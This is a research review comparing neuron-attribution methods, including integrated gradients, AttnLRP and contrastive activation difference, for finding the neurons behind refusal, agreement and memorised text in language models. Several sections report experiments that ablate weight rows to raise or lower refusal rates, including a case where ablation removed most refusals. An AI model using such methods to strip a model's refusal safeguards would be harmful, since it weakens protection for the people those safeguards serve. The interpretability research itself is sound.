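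Input-level interpolation is the simplest remedy when redundant neurons are in different layers. Hanna and colleagues tested it on six tasks in GPT-2 small. With five steps, it found circuits at least as faithful as those from attribution patching. They report that it performed about as well as the slower version from Marks and colleagues, which interpolates one layer at a time. If redundancy between layers had been a serious problem in these tasks, the input-level version should have done better. Circuits based on activation patching, which gives $e$ and $f$ scores of zero, sometimes beat those from both gradient methods. But these experiments used connections between whole heads and MLPs, and single neurons may have many more substitutes.

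### Behaviours that take more than one word

Dai and colleagues used the probability of one answer as the target score, which suits a question with a single correct answer, such as "Dublin". But a refusal and a helpful reply such as "I can help with that" can both begin with "I". If the target score is the probability of "I", integrated gradients will give higher scores to neurons that promote first-person replies, whether or not the model refuses.

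A model can also begin with "Sure" and then give a vague, useless answer. The neurons that make the answer vague may act only at later words, in which case integrated gradients can't identify them from a target score measured before the first word. A better baseline or more steps wouldn't help, because the target score doesn't measure the behaviour in question.

Hanna and colleagues describe a target score that doesn't require choosing words. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to compare the model's usual predictions with its predictions on the path. Attribution patching can't use this target because it takes the gradient at the original prompt, where the two distributions are identical. The divergence is at its minimum of zero there, so the gradient is zero for every neuron. Integrated gradients also takes gradients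 at other points on the path, where the predictions differ, so it can use this target.

This target covers every possible next word, but still only at one position. It also responds to any change in the prediction, so a neuron that affects the topic or tone of a reply can score as highly as one that affects refusal. To cover a whole reply, a researcher would need to use a complete written refusal or graded replies as the target.

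### The impossibility theorem

The theoretical case for integrated gradients rests on its axioms, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two of them, completeness and linearity, limit what the scores can reveal. Even *Interpretability*, a post defending the method, acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on a standard attribution method.

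The theorem is about questions of the form "What happens to the output if this variable changes a little?" Someone who sees only the attributions has to decide between two possible answers, such as "it rises" and "it falls". Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of recognising each answer when it is true, taken for the model on which the test does worst. For any attribution method that satisfies both axioms, and any way of using its scores,

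$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves equality, so no test based on these scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

An example with a single neuron shows why. Suppose the neuron's activation is 0 at the baseline and 1 on the prompt. In one model, the target score equals the activation, so it rises steadily from 0 to 1. In another, the target score rises to 1.2 when the activation reaches 0.9, then falls, passing 1.0 when the activation is 1. Integrated gradients gives the neuron an attribution of 1 in both models, because the total change in the target score is the same. But if a researcher amplifies the activation to 1.1, the target score rises to 1.1 in the first model and falls to 0.8 in the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general case in the same way. For any behaviour near the prompt and any attribution, they construct a model that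 has both by bending the function somewhere between the prompt and the baseline.

The theorem also requires that the baseline lie outside the range of values the question is about, and that the class of possible models be rich enough to contain the bent functions. Neural networks of reasonable size generally meet the second condition, but linear models don't, and integrated gradients describes them correctly.

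Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising an input would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. Integrated gradients with 20 steps did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on the image datasets. None of these experiments involved neurons or language models, and questions about small changes favour a plain gradient.

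The theorem concerns the worst case, and training may rarely produce models like those in the proof, so it doesn't show that integrated gradients usually fails. It also doesn't cover ablation to the baseline, because ablation asks specifically about the effect of moving to that baseline. If only one neuron moves between the baseline and its actual activation, its score is exactly the effect of ablating it. The theorem is more relevant to amplification. A researcher who finds refusal neurons by integrating from zero has no guarantee that doubling their activations will make the model refuse more. Activation difference doesn't satisfy the completeness axiom, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but it offers no such guarantee either.

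The usual improvements to integrated gradients don't remove this limit. Using more steps brings the scores closer to satisfying the completeness axiom, which is one of the theorem's conditions. The theorem also covers expected gradients, because Bilodeau and colleagues define integrated gradients as an average over a distribution of baselines. Input-level interpolation with the simplified formula isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but its scores still combine gradients from points far from the prompt with gradients near it. Arora, Acharya and colleagues argue that their learned mask isn't subject to the theorem, mainly because it is trained directly on the effect the researcher cares about. That is a good reason to expect better results, but it doesn't prove them.

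Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions by running the model many times. Their worked example, which assumed very little about the model, took about 20,000 runs for ten inputs. Testing neurons from a shortlist one at a time can take far fewer runs. Amplifying each of 20 neurons to five levels on 16 prompts takes 1,600 forward passes, or 16 seconds at 100 passes per second.

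## Direct comparisons and what they prove

*Faithfulness to Refusal* compares seven ways of ranking the parts of a language model. The gradient-based rankings did far better than the one based on activation size, but none of the seven uses an activation difference. No published experiment appears to compare CNA with integrated gradients on the same neurons. Existing comparisons either use activation size without a contrast or test sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons.

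### Seven rankings in five models

The researchers ranked rows of weight matrices. Each row produces one number in a layer's output, and zeroing the row fixes that number at zero. In a gated MLP, neuron $j$ has a row $g_j$ for its gate and a row $u_j$ for its second factor. Zeroing either row makes $h_j$ zero on every prompt, which is equivalent to zero-ablating the neuron. The ranking also includes rows of the down projection and attention layers, which don't correspond to neurons.

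Four of the seven rankings use no gradients. One is random, one uses the average size of a row's weights, one combines weight size with the size of the inputs, and one uses the average absolute value of the row's output. The other three are 16-step integrated gradients, AttnLRP (the close relative of RelP), and a combination of the two.

In the first experiment, the researchers zeroed the lowest-ranked 30% of rows and measured perplexity on ordinary text. A good ranking puts dispensable rows at the bottom, so perplexity should stay low. They then zeroed the highest-ranked 30% instead, which should ruin the model. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

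| Ranking | Perplexity without the lowest 30% | Perplexity without the highest 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Weight size × input size | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| AttnLRP | 830 | 8,320,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 1,400,000 |
| AttnLRP and IG combined | 66 | 1,540,000 |

Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. With the activation ranking, removing the supposedly least important rows raised perplexity above that level. The last column matters less, because every ranking destroyed the model. Even a perplexity of 66 means serious damage. With the combined ranking, average accuracy on eight tests was 39%, compared with about 28% for guessing.

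Much of the gradient-based rankings' advantage comes from choosing the right layers. As a control, the researchers zeroed random rows, matching the number that a gradient-based ranking had selected in each layer. Perplexity was 1,301 with the layer counts from integrated gradients and 459 with those from AttnLRP, both far below the 139,874 from the activation ranking. The rows selected by integrated gradients gave 98, much better than its random control, but those selected by AttnLRP gave 830, worse than its random control. The activation ranking may have failed mainly because activations are larger in some layers than in others. CNA could have the same problem, as it also puts raw activations from all layers into one list.

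The activation ranking was also the most stable. Rankings from 8 and 128 text samples had a correlation of 0.994 for activation, 0.965 for integrated gradients and 0.913 for AttnLRP. Finding the same neurons with a new sample of prompts is therefore poor evidence that they are the right ones.

### Making a model refuse by zeroing rows

In the second experiment, the researchers looked for rows that help a model comply with harmful requests, and zeroed them to make it refuse more often. They used 64 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests and gave high scores to rows that promoted compliant openings on the harmful ones only. A penalty protected rows that matter for ordinary text. They tried 36 combinations of penalty strength and number of rows and kept the one with the most refusals, usually requiring that the model refuse no more than 10% of harmless requests.

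The activation ranking wasn't contrastive here either. It used the average size of each neuron's activation, regardless of sign, and didn't subtract activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones. The experiment therefore doesn't directly test activation difference.

Before any change, Llama 3.1 8B refused 49% of requests involving hate and 2% of those involving legal matters, with the other categories in between. Using the gradient-based rankings raised refusals to between 82% and 95% for hate and crime, while the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless requests. Zeroing the rows from the activation ranking lowered refusals for hate from 49% to 12%.

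Ablating the most active rows eliminated three-quarters of the refusals for hate, although the activation ranking did not compare harmful prompts with harmless ones. This would have looked like a success if the researchers had been trying to remove refusals, as Herring and colleagues were. According to the paper, the most active rows include some that refusal happens to depend on. A fall in refusals after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a method has found neurons specific to refusal.

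To check whether the particular rows mattered, the researchers also zeroed random rows in the same layers. They repeated this three times for each type of harm:

| Type of harm | Refusals with AttnLRP's rows (%) | Refusals with random rows in the same layers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81.4 | 27.4 |
| Crime | 92.6 | 26.4 |
| Adult content | 49.8 | 4.3 |
| Medical | 76.8 | 0.3 |
| Legal | 56.0 | 0.5 |

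AttnLRP's rows clearly had an effect that random rows didn't. But the random rows also lowered refusals for hate from about 49% to 27%, so damage unrelated to refusal can evidently make a model refuse less. CNA zeroes a much smaller share of the model, so zeroing random neurons in its place would probably have a smaller effect.

The researchers ran this control only for AttnLRP and only on Llama 3.1 8B, so there is no equivalent control for integrated gradients. The edits also had side effects. The hate and crime edits lowered accuracy on a mathematics test by 22 to 34 percentage points and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests that merely sound harmful from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The medical and legal edits needed so many rows that mathematics accuracy fell to zero.

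Neither gradient method was better overall. Integrated gradients produced more refusals than AttnLRP in nine of ten comparisons on the two smallest Llama models, but the two were about even on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. The two methods also chose mostly different rows. Their top-1% lists had about 6% to 11% of their rows in common (a Jaccard index of 3% to 6%), compared with 1% for two random lists.

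### Finding neurons when the answer is known

In these experiments nobody knows which neurons the model uses. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, solved this by choosing the neurons themselves. They took 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they picked 0.1% or 1% of a model's neurons at random and trained only those neurons' write vectors until the model had memorised the sentence. They then measured recall, the share of the chosen neurons that each method found.

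Their activation score is the size of the activation multiplied by the length of the write vector, averaged over the $T$ tokens of the memorised text:

$$A_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|h_{j,t}|\,\lVert w_j\rVert$$

This isn't a contrast between prompts either. Integrated gradients started from zero activations. The other methods were ablating neurons one at a time and two kinds of learned mask, Slimming and Hard Concrete. With 0.1% of the write vectors trained and each method allowed to name 0.5% of the neurons in each layer, recall was:

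| Method | GPT-2 124M (%) | GPT-2 XL (%) | Pythia 2.8B (%) | Pythia 6.9B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation size | 51.5 | 30.6 | 52.5 | 59.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 84.8 | 29.7 | 30.2 | 39.6 |
| Ablation one at a time | 90.9 | 31.9 | 26.6 | Not run |
| Learned mask, Slimming | 94.4 | 69.5 | 73.9 | 71.0 |
| Learned mask, Hard Concrete | 93.7 | 68.0 | 86.7 | 82.3 |

Integrated gradients was much better than activation size in the smallest model and much worse in the two Pythia models. The ranking also depended on the size of the task. When Chang and colleagues trained 1% of the write vectors and used each method to select 1% of the neurons, integrated gradients beat activation size in all four models, although its recall was only 4% to 21%. Activation size was not the weakest of the five methods in the table's Pythia results, although they describe it as the weakest overall. The learned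 masks did best in every column.

The test may favour activation size because of the way training changes a write vector. If $\ell$ is the training loss and $r_t$ is the residual stream at token $t$, the gradient for the write vector is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j} = \sum_t h_{j,t}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r_t}$$

A neuron that is strongly active on the sentence tends to get a large gradient, while a neuron with zero activation gets none. Training therefore stores the sentence mainly in the active neurons. It probably also lengthens their write vectors, which raises their activation scores further. Some of the chosen neurons may store almost nothing, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that every trained weight contributes. A behaviour learned in ordinary training isn't necessarily stored mainly in active neurons.

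They also tested text that the models had memorised in ordinary training, such as famous quotations and software licences. They zeroed the top 0.5% of neurons in each layer except the lowest and measured how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on the target text and on other memorised texts:

| Method | GPT-2 XL, target / others | Pythia 2.8B, target / others | Pythia 6.9B, target / others |
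|---|---|---|---|
| Activation size | 29.5 / 4.7 | 25.5 / 6.1 | 26.8 / 8.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 / 3.4 | 30.3 / 2.1 | 32.3 / 4.9 |
| Ablation one at a time | 46.1 / 4.8 | 25.9 / 2.5 | Not run |
| Learned mask, Slimming | 57.8 / 6.4 | 45.1 / 7.0 | 48.7 / 11.3 |
| Learned mask, Hard Concrete | 57.1 / 4.8 | 53.2 / 10.5 | 57.7 / 14.7 |

Here integrated gradients erased more of the target than activation size did in all three models, and did less damage to other texts. Activation size presumably did more damage because it also selects neurons that are active on almost any text, many of which an activation difference would leave out. The learned masks erased the most, but in the Pythia models they also damaged other texts more than integrated gradients did.

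Some of this damage may be unavoidable. When Chang and colleagues erased one mailing address from GPT-2 XL, the model also became worse at other addresses, and there was similar confusion among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The neuron selections may be imprecise, or the model may use the same neurons for related texts.

### Comparisons that include a contrast

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) come closest to testing activation difference against gradients. They ranked sparse autoencoder features in four models, using tasks such as naming a country's capital. For one ranking, they sorted prompts by the probability the model gave the answer, then compared each feature's average activation in the top and bottom thirds. For another, they used one backward pass to estimate the effect of zeroing each feature. They then zeroed up to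 ten features from each ranking on new prompts and measured the change in the answer's log-probability.

The features chosen by gradient had the larger average effect in 24 of 28 combinations of model and task. The advantage was large in Gemma 2 9B, small in GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and absent in Gemma 2 2B. The average advantage across all combinations was no longer statistically significant after Guo and colleagues corrected for five comparisons. The test also favoured the gradient, because they chose the set of features with the largest combined effect. The ranking by activation difference did not account for the direction of each feature's effect, so it could mix features that raised the answer's probability with features that lowered it.

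Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on every score that uses only activations and outputs from ordinary prompts. Let $F(x)$ be the target score as a function of the activations $x$, and let $x_1$ be the activations on one of the prompts. Choose a vector $\zeta$ at right angles to all the differences between prompts, and define a second function:

$$\tilde F(x) = F(x) + \zeta\cdot(x-x_1)$$

The extra term is zero on every prompt, so the two functions give identical data. But if an ablation moves the activations by $\Delta$, its effects under the two functions differ by $\zeta\cdot\Delta$. Unless $\Delta$ is a combination of the differences between the prompts' activations, $\zeta\cdot\Delta$ can be any number, so the data don't determine the size or sign of the ablation's effect.

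With 16 prompts, the differences span at most 15 dimensions, while one MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons. Zeroing a single neuron almost always moves the activations partly outside those 15 dimensions, so the ranking from activation difference needs evidence from ablations or gradients. The proof doesn't show that this ranking is usually bad, because it allows functions that training may never produce.

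Guo and colleagues predicted the effect of zeroing a feature from a linear fit to its activation at the last token, which is the only token CNA reads. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the fit predicted little or no effect for about a third of the features they studied, although the gradient showed a noticeable one. Almost none of these features were ever active at the last token.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* compared activation difference with ten-step integrated gradients on refusal, in chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Both methods often picked irrelevant features. In Gemma, the top features from integrated gradients included ones for creativity and programming syntax. Intervening on the features from activation difference reduced Gemma's accuracy on a mathematics test from 62% to 23%, while intervening on those from integrated gradients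 reduced it to 60%. In Llama, neither method reduced mathematics accuracy by more than one percentage point.

The researchers got better results by combining the two methods. They computed a refusal direction, the difference between the average residual streams on harmful and harmless requests. They kept only the features that pointed closest to that direction and ranked them with integrated gradients. As the baseline, they used the activations on the same request with the refusal direction removed. A contrast between prompts can therefore supply the shortlist and baseline that integrated gradients lacks for refusal.

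In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), features chosen by gradient also had larger steering effects than features chosen by correlation. But the researchers measured those effects on the same probe whose gradient they used to choose the features, so the result is unsurprising.

### Where two gradient methods agree

To find the circuit for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues ranked neurons with RelP and used eight-step integrated gradients as a check. The two lists shared 44 of their top 50 neurons, and all 18 neurons in the final circuit were in the top 35 of both. The model has 131,072 neurons, so the overlap can't be due to chance.

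The check shows that freezing the nonlinear operations in RelP didn't distort the top of this ranking. It is weaker evidence that the 18 neurons are the right ones, because Yao and colleagues had taken most of the candidates from the RelP ranking. Both methods also multiply an activation by a gradient of the same target score, so a badly chosen target would make both rankings misleading.

RelP used a baseline of zero, while integrated gradients used the other sentence in the pair. Yao and colleagues also tried RelP with the difference between the two sentences, and the top 50 neurons were in the same order. This is surprising because a baseline of zero can give high scores to neurons that are always active. The order probably stayed the same because their sentences were balanced between singular and plural subjects.

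Let $h_P$ and $h_S$ be a neuron's activations on the plural and singular sentences, and suppose that each unit of activation raises the logit of "are" relative to "is" by $g$. The target score is the preference for the correct verb, so the gradient is $g$ on plural sentences and $-g$ on singular ones. The average scores are

$$\text{from zero: } \frac{h_P\,g - h_S\,g}{2} = \frac{g\,(h_P-h_S)}{2}, \qquad \text{from the other sentence: } g\,(h_P-h_S)$$

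The two methods' scores differ by a factor of two, so they rank neurons identically, and both give zero to a neuron with the same activation on both sentences. This holds only if the gradient is about the same size on both kinds of sentence. When it is, a researcher can remove always-active neurons without matching the sentences word for word, as long as the set is balanced and the target score reverses between the two kinds.

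Overlap was much lower further down the list. When Yao and colleagues compared two versions of RelP that differed in whether the gradient could pass through later MLPs, the two shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. This may help explain why AttnLRP and integrated gradients shared so few rows for refusal. The top 1% in Llama 3.1 8B is nearly 14,000 rows, many of which may have had almost equal scores. Refusal is also a more complicated behaviour than agreement.

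### What a change in behaviour proves

A successful edit is poor evidence that a method has found the part of the model responsible for a behaviour. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) argued that editing success and localisation are uncorrelated. Gradient training can adjust many weights at once, so it may produce the desired answer even in a part of the model that had little to do with the original answer. Chang and colleagues chose ablation for this reason. Zeroing neurons gives the researcher much less freedom to create a new behaviour, so the result should depend more on which neurons the method selected.

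Ablation can also mislead, because other parts of the model may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) showed that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another layer compensated, even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might be expected to encourage backups. Suppose a neuron adds 1.0 to the target score and later layers make up for 0.7 when it is gone. Ablation then shows an effect of only 0.3, which is the correct effect of removing the neuron but much less than it normally contributes.

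McGrath and colleagues studied whole layers, but other experiments show that the effects of neurons don't simply add up. Chang and colleagues ablated neurons in Pythia 2.8B one at a time to find the most important ones, which should work if neurons' effects are independent. Ablating the neurons they found this way erased less of the target text than ablating those chosen by integrated gradients. Memorised text was also spread over many layers. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing 0.1% of the neurons in each of 47 layers erased more than zeroing the same total number in any single layer except one near the bottom, where the ablation also badly damaged other texts.

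Both sets of rows made Llama refuse, perhaps because the model has several separate routes to a compliant reply and blocking any one of them is enough. But both sets could also belong to the same route. In Llama 3.1 8B, integrated gradients favoured early layers and AttnLRP favoured late ones, so the first set may act through the second. A researcher could test this by zeroing the early rows while holding the outputs of the late rows at their original values. If the extra refusals disappeared, the two methods would have found different stages of one mechanism. This can't fully explain why the methods chose different rows, because in Qwen3-8B both favoured early layers and still had few rows in common.

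A ranking can also be correct for one version of a model and wrong for the next. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the common practice of locating the parts of a model that perform a task and fine-tuning only those parts. The parts they used were whole weight matrices in attention heads and MLPs. On arithmetic in Mistral 7B, training 800 located parts gave better results than training the whole model, but hardly better than training 800 random parts. Locating the parts after a full round of fine-tuning instead of before improved the results substantially.

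They conclude that different parts of the model come to perform the task during training, so the original map goes out of date. MLPs changed less than attention, which is mildly encouraging for neuron rankings, although a matrix can keep its role while its individual neurons change. Locating the parts first had little practical benefit, even for a task that depends mainly on MLPs. When they made a model forget biological knowledge, the forgetting score was 0.736 with located parts and 0.716 with random ones. If fine-tuning the selected neurons doesn't help, the ranking may still have been right for the original model.

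### The experiment that is still missing

Circuit faithfulness and completeness depend only on which neurons are in the circuit, not on how a researcher found them. Anyone with CNA's list of neurons and a target score could therefore compute both, although Herring and colleagues write that standard faithfulness metrics don't apply directly to CNA because it uses activation differences instead of RelP scores.

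A fair comparison would use the same model, prompts and number of neurons for every method. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the lists could contain 46, 459 and 4,588 neurons (0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of the total). The methods should include raw activation difference, activation difference corrected for scale, a single gradient, RelP and integrated gradients. The first run should score neurons at only the last token, as CNA does, so that differences between the lists come from the scores. A second run could use every token.

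A direct comparison should test both agreement and refusal. Agreement would show how much the gradient adds when the target score is obvious. For refusal, the gradient methods could use the difference in log-probability between several written refusals and several compliant replies. The final measure should be the model's own complete replies to new requests, graded for whether they help, because testing the gradient methods on their own target would give them an advantage.

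Four controls would rule out the most likely false successes:

| Control | What it would rule out |
|---|---|
| Random neurons from the same layers with similarly large activations | General damage from ablating active neurons |
| CNA with the labels "harmful" and "harmless" shuffled | A preference for neurons with large or noisy activations |
| CNA's neurons for an unrelated task, such as naming capitals | Damage from ablating any contrastive neurons in the late layers |
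| Harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses | Neurons that recognise harm without causing refusal |

Shuffling the labels is an especially useful control because it keeps CNA's formula and removes only the information about refusal. If ablating the neurons chosen with shuffled labels also reduced refusals, the original result would be much weaker evidence that CNA finds the neurons behind refusal.

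The number of test prompts matters too. If a model refuses 30% of 100 requests, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times 0.7}{100}} \approx 4.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so even a gap of ten points could be chance. With 500 requests, the standard error falls to about 2.9 points, and giving every method the same requests would reduce it further.

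Researchers should compare how many neurons each method needs to reach the same reduction in refusals, and how much ablating those neurons damages the model's other abilities. If 46 neurons from integrated gradients reduced refusals as much as 459 from CNA, most of CNA's list would probably be unnecessary. If both methods needed similar numbers of neurons and did similar damage, the gradient would add little for refusal, and CNA would be the better choice because it is simpler. If they succeeded with different neurons, ablating both lists together and then restoring each in turn would help show whether the model has one mechanism or two.
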